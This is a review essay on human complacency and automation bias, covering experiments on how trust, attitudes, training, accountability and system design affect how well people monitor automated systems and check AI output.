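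Attitudes that people form during early use may be harder to change than those they arrive with. In Holland and Neyedli (2025), *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, 80 online workers judged 300 times whether an image contained more orange or more blue. The colours were split 51 to 49, so the task was very hard without the automated assistant. For half the participants, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in six steps, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 50%. All participants learned the right answer after every trial.

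The participants who began with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust changed significantly as reliability changed. By the last 50 trials, the first group's assistant was no better than chance, yet they trusted it more than the others trusted one that was always right. The published test overstates the evidence for this difference because it treats each person's repeated ratings as independent. Even on the most cautious assumption, that each person in effect gave a single rating, a difference of this size would be narrowly significant (*p* ≈ .03).

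This looks like the premature commitment that Langer described. Accuracy followed the assistant's reliability in both groups, and more closely in the group that started with a perfect assistant. So those participants apparently kept following the assistant's advice as it got worse. But Holland and Neyedli did not measure how often people tried to judge the image themselves.

Nearly all these studies measure trust or reliance as the outcome. An exception is Drzakowski's (2005) master's thesis, *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, which treats using automation and monitoring it as separate decisions, either of which people can get wrong. In the study, 253 students searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could use an automatic screener to help. Trust in the screener and liking for it had significant positive effects on both use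 and monitoring.

If students who trusted the screener more also monitored it more, that is the opposite of what the attitude account predicts. The result may be explained by how the thesis measured monitoring: it counted how often students disagreed with the screener, and students who used the screener more had more opportunities to disagree. To find out whether trust makes people careless, a researcher would have to compare how often they checked per use. The thesis also concerned attitudes toward this particular screener, and those attitudes may have been partly a response to how it behaved.

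### Ambiguous and clear performance

Even after long use, a system's performance record may be hard to interpret, which leaves people more room to see what they expect. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) tested this in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*. They measured people's conscious propensity to trust machines with a questionnaire, and attitudes people may be unaware of with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when automation shares a category with good things than when it shares one with bad things scores as having a favourable implicit attitude.

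Participants then did an X-ray screening task with an automated aid. The researchers varied how many errors the aid made and how obvious they were, so that its performance was clearly good, clearly poor or ambiguous. When it was ambiguous, a favourable implicit attitude and a high propensity to trust each raised trust in the aid, and their effects were additive. When the errors were obvious, the two interacted, and trust was higher among participants who scored high on both than among the other participants.

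Attitudes therefore mattered even without ambiguity, although ambiguity changed how they worked. Some people's attitudes stayed favourable despite clear evidence that the machine performed badly. The two kinds of attitude were also not significantly correlated, so a questionnaire may miss some of the attitudes people bring to a machine, and people may be unable to say accurately why they trust it. This may also help explain why questionnaires predict monitoring so poorly, but the outcome was again trust, and an implicit attitude that changes trust might still have little effect on checking.

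How ambiguous a system's performance seems depends partly on the person monitoring it. In the standard laboratory task, missed faults leave no trace, so only someone who looks at the gauges often can clearly see that the automation is performing poorly. If attitudes have the most influence when performance is ambiguous, they should most influence people who already check little. Changes in reliability give even an inattentive person some evidence about the system, which might be why complacency potential was related to monitoring in Prinzel's 2001 study only when reliability stayed constant.

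### The first failure

A favourable attitude can also make people judge a machine more harshly when it fails. Researchers call the tendency to regard automation as infallible the "perfect automation schema". *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* describes this assumption as common among people who have not yet seen a system perform, and gives the example of ChatGPT users who trusted its output before learning that it could invent references. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure a person experiences strongly influences how they deal with the system from then on.

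Merritt and colleagues explain in their work on the AICP-R that the schema has two parts, high expectations of how well automation will perform and the all-or-none belief that it works either perfectly or not at all. Scores on the two parts are only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs seem to make trust fragile. People can expect a machine to do well and still forgive an occasional mistake. In the study that developed the questionnaire, only all-or-none beliefs predicted how far trust fell after errors. *Trust in the Danger Zone* likewise found that all-or-none thinking was among the most robust predictors of lower trust in a robot that assessed threats.

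Disappointment may also explain why people often underrate imperfect automation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect flawless performance and then give errors too much weight. The engineering students who underrated their alarms in the study by Onnasch and colleagues fit this pattern.

Holland and Neyedli's results are hard to reconcile with a strong first failure effect. Half their participants used an assistant that was perfect for 50 trials and then began to fail, but these participants' trust did not drop significantly. The difficulty of the task may explain this. According to *Learning From the Slips of Others*, an automation error stands out more when the person could easily have done the task themselves. Nobody could easily tell a 51% orange image from a 49% orange one, so the assistant's mistakes may have seemed excusable. The picture experiment provides weak evidence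 of the same effect. When the aid and the final answer were both wrong, trust fell slightly more among people who had been right at first than among those who had not, though the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = .07).

A sharp fall in trust can be an overreaction, but it is appropriate if the system really has become worse. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, note earlier research in which people with high expectations and a high propensity to trust lost the most trust when automation failed. They infer that people who are not predisposed to trust automation may be the most likely to use imperfect systems well. But *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) compared people's expectations with their responses to changing reliability in a baggage-screening task with 225 participants, and found that those who expected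 automation to be trustworthy not only lost more trust when the aid got worse but also gained more when it improved.

These findings suggest that the same attitude could cause opposite monitoring errors at different times. Someone who believes that machines work perfectly or not at all might hardly check a new system, then check far more than necessary after noticing a failure. That person's checking could look normal when averaged over a session, and a correlation between attitude and average detection would miss both errors. Researchers could look for this pattern by recording checks separately before and after the first failure that each person notices. Monitoring can change quickly, as it did after the first missed fault in the experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, but they did not relate the change to the students' expectations.

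People's trust also changes over time in different ways, which *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024) used to sort them into three groups. One group, the "disbelievers", were the least likely to follow an automated threat detector's recommendations blindly. This behavior is a much closer measure of monitoring than a trust rating is. Personal characteristics predicted which group someone belonged to with 70% accuracy. How much better that is than guessing depends on the group sizes. If 60% of people belonged to the largest group, always guessing that group would be right 60% of the time.

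### Understanding the system

Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance mainly when a system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for people to understand the automation completely. General attitudes toward machines should therefore have less effect on how much people rely on a system they understand well.

The best evidence on understanding comes from people at work. Balfe and colleagues observed 21 British railway signallers, each with at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains according to the timetable. Signallers watch ARS and step in when they expect it to make a poor choice. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so they have to anticipate it. An observer sat with each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon and recorded every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating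 or doing something unrelated to signalling ("quiet time"). Afterwards, each signaller rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS.

The signallers behaved very differently, even at the same workstation with nearly the same traffic. They spent between 16% and 73% of the time purely monitoring, between 1% and 19% intervening and between 4% and 66% in quiet time. The researchers attributed the differences to the individuals, but repeat observations of three signallers give only mixed support for that. One behaved almost identically both times. Another behaved differently across the two sessions because of disruption on the line. The third intervened much more on one day than on the other, although the same workstation was running smoothly on both.

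Balfe and colleagues classed each signaller as low, medium or high on each activity relative to others at the same workstation, to allow for differences between workstations. Signallers who intervened little agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions, found it more predictable, and trusted it more overall. Those with more quiet time agreed more strongly that ARS is easy to understand, and that it is probably right when they are unsure about one of its decisions.

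Trust had no significant relationship with monitoring itself, but that comparison involved only eight low monitors and six high ones, so it was likely to detect only a difference larger than about one and a half standard deviations. Quiet time is a less direct measure of monitoring, but signallers with more of it did monitor less. Those signallers' confidence in decisions they were unsure about is therefore some evidence that trust is linked to less monitoring. The evidence is weak because the researchers compared answers to 19 statements for each of three activities, and about three of those 57 comparisons would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, seven of them for intervention.

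Balfe and colleagues concluded that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems, but their study was poorly suited to showing this. All the signallers used the same system, so its actual reliability could not explain differences in their behaviour, even if it strongly affected how all of them behaved. Their understanding of the system did vary, so it could correlate with behaviour.

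The study also does not establish that understanding reduces intervention. A signaller who often sees ARS make mistakes may both intervene more and describe it as unpredictable. The idea that general attitudes matter less among people with good understanding is still untested, because the questionnaire covered only ARS. Testing it would require measuring signallers' attitudes toward automation in general and comparing how well those attitudes predict checking among signallers who know the system well and those who don't.

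Even so, a single trust score would miss distinctions the signallers made in their answers. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, and they strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves, but all but one used it during the observations, stepping in for particular trains or sections of track. As Lee and See point out, reliance is often a matter of degree, and describing it as on or off leaves out most of what these signallers do.

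### When an attitude suits the system

If attitudes change how much people trust or check automation, whether that change helps depends on the system. The same level of trust can be too high for one system and too low for another.

Suppose a person receives 1,000 outputs from an automated system. The person loses 1 point for each output they check and 20 points for each error they miss. They randomly choose which outputs to check, and a check always catches any error. Someone who generally trusts machines checks 20% of the outputs, and someone who generally distrusts them checks 80%.

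| System | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Cost of checking 20% | Cost of checking 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% right | 10 | 200 + (8 × 20) = 360 | 800 + (2 × 20) = 840 |
| 80% right | 200 | 200 + (160 × 20) = 3,400 | 800 + (40 × 20) = 1,600 |

The trusting person's habit saves 480 with the better system but costs an extra 1,800 with the worse one. The distrustful person misses fewer errors with both systems but has lower total costs only with the worse one, so a favourable attitude toward automation can improve or harm performance, depending on the system.

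In this example, each check is a loss of 1 but prevents a loss of 20 if the output is wrong, so checking is worthwhile when more than 5% of outputs are wrong. People therefore only need to know whether a system's reliability is above or below 95%, not its exact value. If a missed error were a loss of 200, the threshold would be 99.5%, and the distrustful person would do better with both systems.

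For someone new to a system, a general attitude is a guess about what most systems are like. With these costs, the trusting habit costs less than the sceptical one only if good systems outnumber poor ones by more than 3.75 to 1. A favourable attitude could be reasonable for someone who has mostly used excellent equipment and still lead to high costs the first time they use a poor system. Over 1,000 outputs from each system, a person who learned to check 20% of the good system's outputs and 80% of the poor one's would incur a total cost of 1,960, compared with 3,760 for the habitual truster and 2,440 for the habitual sceptic.

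Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two other properties of well-placed trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Holland and Neyedli's participants showed almost no resolution, because their trust changed little as reliability varied between 50% and 100%. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or occasions rather than to the whole system. Students in the Manzey group's experiments showed some specificity when missed alarms led them to watch for more missed alarms but not to doubt the aid's diagnoses.

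Knowing when to trust a system can matter more than having the right overall level of trust. Suppose that 180 of the worse system's 200 errors occur in 200 outputs that a knowledgeable person can recognise as difficult. If each check counts as 1 unit of loss and each missed error as 20, checking only those outputs gives a loss of 200 from the checks and 400 from the 20 missed errors, for a total of 600. Checking 200 outputs at random gives a loss of 3,400, and checking all 1,000 gives a loss of 1,000. A signaller does much the same by leaving ARS alone on a normal afternoon and watching it closely during disruption.

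## What selection, training and design studies reveal about the cause

If people become complacent because of attitudes they already hold, employers should be able to reduce complacency by choosing people with different attitudes or changing the attitudes of those they have. If people become complacent because the system has been reliable, changing what they experience while using it should work better. The results of these remedies can therefore help to test the two explanations, but a remedy can also work without addressing the cause. For example, a louder GPS alarm would have helped the Royal Majesty's officers regardless of why they stopped checking.

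### Choosing people by questionnaire

If an employer hires the applicants whose questionnaire scores suggest they will monitor best, the expected gain in detection, in standard deviations, is *r* × *i*. The correlation between score and detection is *r*, and *i* is how many standard deviations the average score of those hired lies above the average for all applicants. For the better half of a normal distribution, *i* is 0.80, so a correlation of .30 would raise average detection by 0.24 standard deviations. Even .30 is generous, because the rough estimate for a general attitude that affects checking only through trust in the particular system is .19, which would give a gain of 0.15.

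In the 2009 experiment by Singh, Tiwari and Singh, detection rates under the worst automation had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so 0.24 standard deviations is about 8 points. Varying the automation's reliability in the 1993 experiment changed detection rates by 49 points. To match that through selection, with a correlation of .30, an employer would have to hire people averaging 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, or about one applicant in 500,000. The comparison is rough because the standard deviation comes from a different experiment, and no airline would make its autopilot erratic to keep pilots alert. But the difference between 8 and 49 points is too large for those problems to account for.

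Selection also turns away many good monitors. With a correlation of .30, 40% of rejected applicants (½ − arcsin(.30)/π) would have monitored better than the median applicant. And if the employer's equipment is excellent, hiring people who distrust machines may mean paying for checks that are not worth making.

Even if selecting people with low CPRS scores improved monitoring, it would not prove that attitudes cause complacency. People with high scores also tend to be absent-minded, so selection could work even if attitudes had no effect. A better test would be to change people's attitudes and then measure how well they monitor.

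### Practice and instruction

If people miss automation failures because they lack skill, more practice should help. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, review several experiments in which participants first did the whole of the standard laboratory task by hand for either 30 or 60 minutes. The longer practice did not significantly improve their detection of automation failures. Because these comparisons included no group without practice, they show only that a second half hour adds little, not that practice is useless. Telling participants that they were succeeding or failing also had no overall effect on detection.

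Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested instruction more directly. In a study described in her NASA report *Automation* and published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), 144 students worked on a simulated flight, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

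Some students learned only that they could check the aid's directives, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what errors this causes, and how to prevent them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

None of this significantly changed how many unannounced events they missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. But the briefing on over-reliance did reduce how often they followed wrong directives:

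| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, plus briefing on over-reliance | 2.59 |

The "Verify" prompt made no difference.

Skitka reports that the briefed group did significantly better than both others, with *F*(2, 72) = 12.80, but the published means and standard deviations do not support so large a value. If 32 individuals or pairs received each kind of instruction, *F* is about 3.8 (*p* ≈ .03). The briefed group still did clearly better than the group with the ordinary instructions, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Its advantage over the group that had to check is no longer significant, so being told to check may have produced part of the improvement.

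This effect is much larger than selection could offer, and the briefing took only a few minutes. It gives the attitude account some support, because the briefing alone changed behaviour while the aid's record stayed the same. However, the briefing concerned human weaknesses rather than whether machines deserve trust, so it may have worked without changing anyone's opinion of automation. It might also have had the drawback of making students slower to follow correct directives.

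The briefing may have failed to reduce missed events because nothing on the screen reminded students of it at the right moment. People can doubt a wrong directive when they see it, but they notice an event that the aid fails to announce only if they are already looking.

### A second person and personal responsibility

Adding a second person also did not help Skitka's students. Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. If one person misses 31% of unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%. That estimate is optimistic, because some events are harder for everyone to spot and the second student also had multiplication problems to do.

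Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task, as a reason to expect this. In a 1989 experiment that she cites, people watching for brief flashes on a screen in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. People may treat an automated aid like a colleague and make less effort in the same way. In another of Skitka's experiments, 39 students rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Those who gave higher ratings missed more unannounced events (*r* = .44) and followed more wrong directives (*r* = .66). But they gave the ratings after the session, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

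Researchers have tested this idea by holding people accountable for their performance. In an experiment with 181 participants, published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a related result from 52 students who had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable aid, but only when they were not held accountable.

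Accountability changes how much a missed failure matters to the person watching, but not the machine's record or people's general opinion of machines, so neither simple account predicts its effect. By the square-root formula for the best interval between checks, an operator who bears only a quarter of the loss from an unnoticed failure would check half as often as the employer would want. Such an operator may check too little even when they judge the machine accurately.

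An attitude theorist could reply that strong incentives override attitudes that would otherwise show in behaviour. If so, the attitude is one influence among several rather than the main cause.

In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, professional pilots flew airline-style flights in a simulator, with opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling some of them that they would be held accountable did not significantly change their performance. A later look at the data showed that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots tend to do both. Perhaps the instruction added little because pilots already expect to answer for their flying, whereas students in a laboratory are not normally held accountable for their performance.

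Accountability has drawbacks too. People who fear blame may check far more than is worthwhile, and an employer can hold someone responsible for missed failures only if it finds out about them.

### Handing the task back

If a steady routine causes complacency, interrupting the routine should reduce it. Mustapha Mouloua, Parasuraman and others tested this by temporarily returning the automated task to the operator. Their work appears in a collection edited by Morrison, *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993).

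Eighteen people did the standard three tasks for 90 minutes, with automation monitoring the engine gauges. After 40 minutes, one group had to monitor the gauges by hand for ten minutes. A second group had to do this only if they had been monitoring poorly, and a third kept the automation throughout. Until then, all three groups had caught about 35% of automation failures. Once the automation was back on, the first two groups caught about 57%. People detected over 75% of engine faults under manual control, so the ten minutes recovered roughly half of the drop in detection under automation.

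This experiment was small, with about six people in each group, but Parasuraman and colleagues reported the same pattern in 1996, and experienced pilots also improved. The gain faded with time. In a further experiment, handing the task back twice kept detection higher for longer.

As far as anyone knows, people's general attitude and the automation's reliability stayed the same here, while their recent experience changed. This favours the broad form of the system account, in which complacency grows out of using the machine. An extra half hour of manual work before the automation came on did not help, but ten minutes in the middle did. This timing fits the learning explanation behind *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, because people have nothing to unlearn until the automation has been running for a while.

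Skitka's briefing did not change how many events people missed, but temporarily returning manual control to them reduced the number, which also fits the learning explanation. However, the two remedies were tested in different experiments with different tasks. The manual-control experiment had no group that stopped for ten minutes to do something else, so part of the benefit may have come from the break in routine. The manual period may also have reminded people how often engine faults occurred and lowered their trust in the automation.

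A break might help simply because people cannot pay attention for long. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that limits on attention may be biological and that training and motivation cannot reliably overcome them. They cite a review that found performance declining within 5 to 15 minutes in occupations from lifeguarding to air traffic control. They therefore favour rotating staff and redesigning jobs over trying to improve workers.

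Limited attention cannot be the whole cause of complacency, because people with variable automation in the 1993 experiment kept monitoring well for two hours. Sharpe and colleagues leave open whether there is a fixed biological limit, and call for experiments that compare redesigning jobs with trying to improve operators in the same simulation.

Temporarily handing the task back to people can lead to more missed faults than it prevents. In these experiments, the automation corrected 87.5% of engine faults and people caught 35% of the rest, for a combined total of 91.9%. During ten minutes of manual control, people caught about 75% of faults, 17 percentage points below that total. Afterwards, they caught 57% of the faults the automation missed, which raised the combined total to 94.6%, a gain of 2.7 points. That gain would have to last just over an hour to make up for the ten minutes of manual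 work, and the researchers followed it for only 40 minutes.

On these figures, an employer who cared only about the number of faults corrected would leave the automation on. Returning control to operators is easier to justify if the faults that automation misses are the most serious, or if operators need to keep up their manual skills. The automation could also keep running in the background during the manual period and correct whatever the operator missed, which would prevent most of the drop in faults corrected.

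Switching too often may also hurt performance. In another paper in Morrison's collection, Brian Hilburn and colleagues let people automate a tracking task for two minutes at a time. In a preliminary analysis, people performed worse in sessions with more switches, though they may have switched more because they were already struggling. Performance seemed to suffer less when the operator, rather than the computer, decided when to switch.

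### Showing how confident the system is

Someone who knows only that a system is right 80% of the time cannot tell which outputs to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether information about each case would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest also received continual updates on the aid's confidence.

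Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. They adjusted their reliance on the aid when they had better information about it, though nobody had tried to change their general attitude. This fits both the system account and the view that people often monitor a system badly because they cannot tell when monitoring is worthwhile.

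Confidence displays do not always help. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), people chose prescription drug plans under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, with advice from an automated aid. The displays showed the aid's confidence in forms such as numbers, colours and faces, and one condition had no display. Neither trust nor performance differed between people with and without a display.

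Price points out that earlier studies had generally given people confidence information in every condition. Her task also required people to compare many plans on many features, which may have left them little attention for anything else. Extra information helps only if people have time to use it, and they may also overlook it, as the Royal Majesty's officers overlooked the "DR" and "SOL" on their GPS receiver.

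The other difficulty is that the system's confidence ratings have to be accurate, which Price notes is hard to achieve. A display that shows high confidence in a wrong answer directs the operator's attention away from the case that needs it. Operators would then be complacent about the confidence rating instead of the system's output.

### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act also addresses over-reliance. It requires people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring, education and credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

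That wording is closest to the attitude account, because it places the problem in the overseer's mind and treats awareness as protection. Skitka's briefing comes closest to testing this. Students briefed on over-reliance followed fewer wrong directives, but they still followed 43% of them, and they missed unannounced events about as often as the other students. A provider that only added a warning to the user manual could therefore expect limited benefits.

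Another clause of the same article is closer to the system account. It requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies. Accurate confidence information for each case would serve that purpose. However, the article concerns what overseers can do, and someone who can monitor a system may still not do it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

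## Whether the findings hold for people checking AI output

Many people now supervise AI systems by reading their output, such as summaries, diagnoses, code or commands proposed by an AI agent. Most experiments on complacent monitoring used simulated engine gauges, and AI output differs from gauges in ways that could change the results.

The gauge automation did one job, and the experimenter set how often it failed. An AI system does many jobs and may be excellent at one and poor at another, so a reviewer who has checked its translations knows little about its arithmetic. Its errors can also look like correct answers. A person can see at a glance that a gauge's pointer is off centre, but an invented court case reads much like a real one. Confirming that the case exists takes longer, and checking a whole document can take as long as writing it. Many people also hold strong views about AI before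 they use a particular system, whereas few participants in the 1993 experiment can have had strong views about engine monitors.

If the attitude account is right, prior views should matter more for AI output than for gauges, because attitudes have more influence when performance is ambiguous, and reviewers who like AI should miss more errors than those who distrust it. If the system account is right, reviewers are likely to relax after a run of good output and become wary after bad output, but only if they can tell good output from bad. If watching less is often sensible, people are likely to check least when errors are rare or harmless and when checking takes a lot of effort.

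Few studies record whether people check an AI's answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. All 18 studies they tabulated examined whether people acted on the AI's answers, but only six examined checking and two doubt. Acting on a wrong answer doesn't show that someone failed to check it, because they may have checked carefully and been fooled.

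### Sceptical and favourable reviewers

Like the CPRS studies, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured people's attitudes first and then counted the errors they missed. On each of ten screens, online workers saw a table from a company report and a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and said whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand. They scored answers to the last seven screens, four of which showed a wrong figure. Of the 2,784 workers, 1,230 had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier.

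The more sceptical half of those 1,230 workers accepted fewer wrong figures than the more favourable half and were more accurate overall. According to Beck and colleagues, attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

This is better evidence for the attitude account than the CPRS studies provide. The survey asked about AI, and every screen attributed the figure to "the AI", so the attitude measured was more relevant to the behaviour than in the CPRS studies, which compared opinions of technology such as cash machines with glances at a gauge. The sample of 1,230 was also about 30 times as large as the largest in the experiments that compared CPRS scores with missed failures. But a sample that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as .08, so the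 effect could be real but small. Sceptical workers may also have been better at reading tables, a skill the researchers did not measure separately.

The workers missed many errors even though they had nothing else to do, whereas people in the gauge experiments whose only task was monitoring caught nearly every failure. This is probably because the AI's errors were harder to recognise. Workers gave the right answer 82% of the time when the AI's figure contained a misprint or an invented number, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules about which emissions count. Competing tasks may therefore matter less when people check AI output, because checking can be demanding enough by itself to make them miss errors.

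Characteristics other than attitudes also affect who accepts an AI's mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone got about 46% of the puzzles right. With the assistant, participants got 71% right when its answer was correct and about 31% when it was wrong.

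*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, but so did people with lower fluid intelligence and those who enjoy hard thinking less. The only way to check the answer to a puzzle is to solve it, so someone who finds the puzzle too hard may accept a wrong answer whatever they think of AI. The accuracy figures reflect how often people accepted the advice and cannot show how many tried to check it.

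Earlier work on military decisions has a similar limitation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Testing only for a straight-line relationship could miss much of this pattern.

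However, switching does not necessarily show over-reliance. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

Task skill also makes it harder to interpret a follow-up with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations, and the comparison group after 23%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. This description made almost no difference to how often the comparison group switched. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggested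 that military training might be the reason.

But the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the others. They may have switched less because they could identify the aircraft themselves. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and attitudes toward AI may have changed in between.

### One attitude, many systems

The sceptical workers in the emissions experiment had an advantage partly because the AI was so often wrong. They rejected more wrong figures, but they also rejected more correct ones. Suppose that scepticism makes people 10 percentage points more likely to reject any figure, right or wrong. When four figures in seven are wrong, as they were here, this raises accuracy by 1.4 points. If only 5% were wrong, it would lower accuracy by 9 points. The experiment therefore shows that sceptics did better with a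 poor AI, but not that they make better reviewers in general.

The right level of suspicion depends on the AI system, because some systems may guess far more often than others when they can't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of factual questions correctly. On the other half, the first model gives wrong answers to 2% of the questions and the second to 60%, and both decline to answer the rest. About 2% of the first model's answers would then be wrong, compared with about 38% of the second's. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as having to make a check, as in the earlier example, it would be worth checking every answer from the second model and none from the first.

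Someone's opinion of "AI" could not be right about both models. It may also combine several beliefs, some favorable to AI and others unfavorable. The cadets and the comparison group had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). Yet the cadets were more excited about AI, more worried about its dangers, and much less likely to think it more accurate than people. The last belief seems the most relevant to whether someone checks an answer, but the average trust scores don't show how the groups differed on it.

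Some studies have tried to change people's attitudes directly, which is a better test of cause than comparing people who already differ. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, interventions that drew attention to the sources of information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false AI-written claims. In another, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes made little difference to how readily they took its diagnostic advice.

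In three kinds of task, people became better at detecting an AI system's errors when they read more specific information about where it tended to fail. As in the life-support experiments, people seem to watch best for the failures they know about.

### When nobody marks the answers

Errors in AI output can disappear without trace if nobody notices them, as faults did in the gauge experiments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments that show how much this matters. Students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for one answer. Over the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student.

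In the first experiment, with 123 students, the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of students, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, with 128 students, the researchers did not reveal the answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

Students had felt unsure about the fifth question, so they had little reason to resist the assistant. In a third experiment, the researchers chose a question that each student had answered correctly and confidently, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the assistant with the perfect record persuaded 67% of students and the one with the worst record persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

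These results support the system account, but only when people know the system's record. Students relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and their reliance fell only when they had evidence of errors. Without feedback, they behaved much like the trusting person in the earlier learning model, who checks few outputs and counts the rest as successes. This pattern is what one would expect if the students arrived with a favourable attitude, though Jones and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand.

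Students' ratings of the assistant also didn't match their behavior. In the second experiment, they correctly rated the always-correct assistant as making fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, but they were equally likely to accept the final answer from either. Neither the ratings nor the acceptance rates measure how carefully students checked the answers. The researchers had told students not to look anything up and had instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible.

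The emissions experiment also varied how accurate the AI was at first. Half the workers saw three correct figures first and the other half saw three wrong ones, but this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have held firm views already, or may have judged each table on its own. A third possibility is that many did not realise the early figures were wrong, since they had to work that out for themselves.

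An experiment with videos comes closer to recording actual checking. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people three rounds of questions about news and history. The answers were in short video clips, and most participants could also ask an AI assistant that had analysed the clips. The software recorded whether people watched the part of the clip containing the answer. For some participants, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third.

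Between the first and third rounds, the share of questions that people answered by watching the relevant part without asking the AI fell by 10 percentage points for clips under a minute and 6 points for longer ones. The share they answered by asking the AI without watching that part rose by 15 points for the shorter clips and 17 points for the longer ones. When the assistant began giving false answers, people who had not watched the relevant part got about 20% of the questions right but were nearly as confident as everyone else.

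This looks like complacency growing as the assistant built up a good record, but participants may have watched less because they were tired or had learned to use the chat window. The experiment cannot rule out these explanations because it had no group whose assistant was erratic from the start. It also cannot test the effect of prior attitudes well, because Møller and colleagues asked about trust in AI only after the last round, when some participants had already received false answers.

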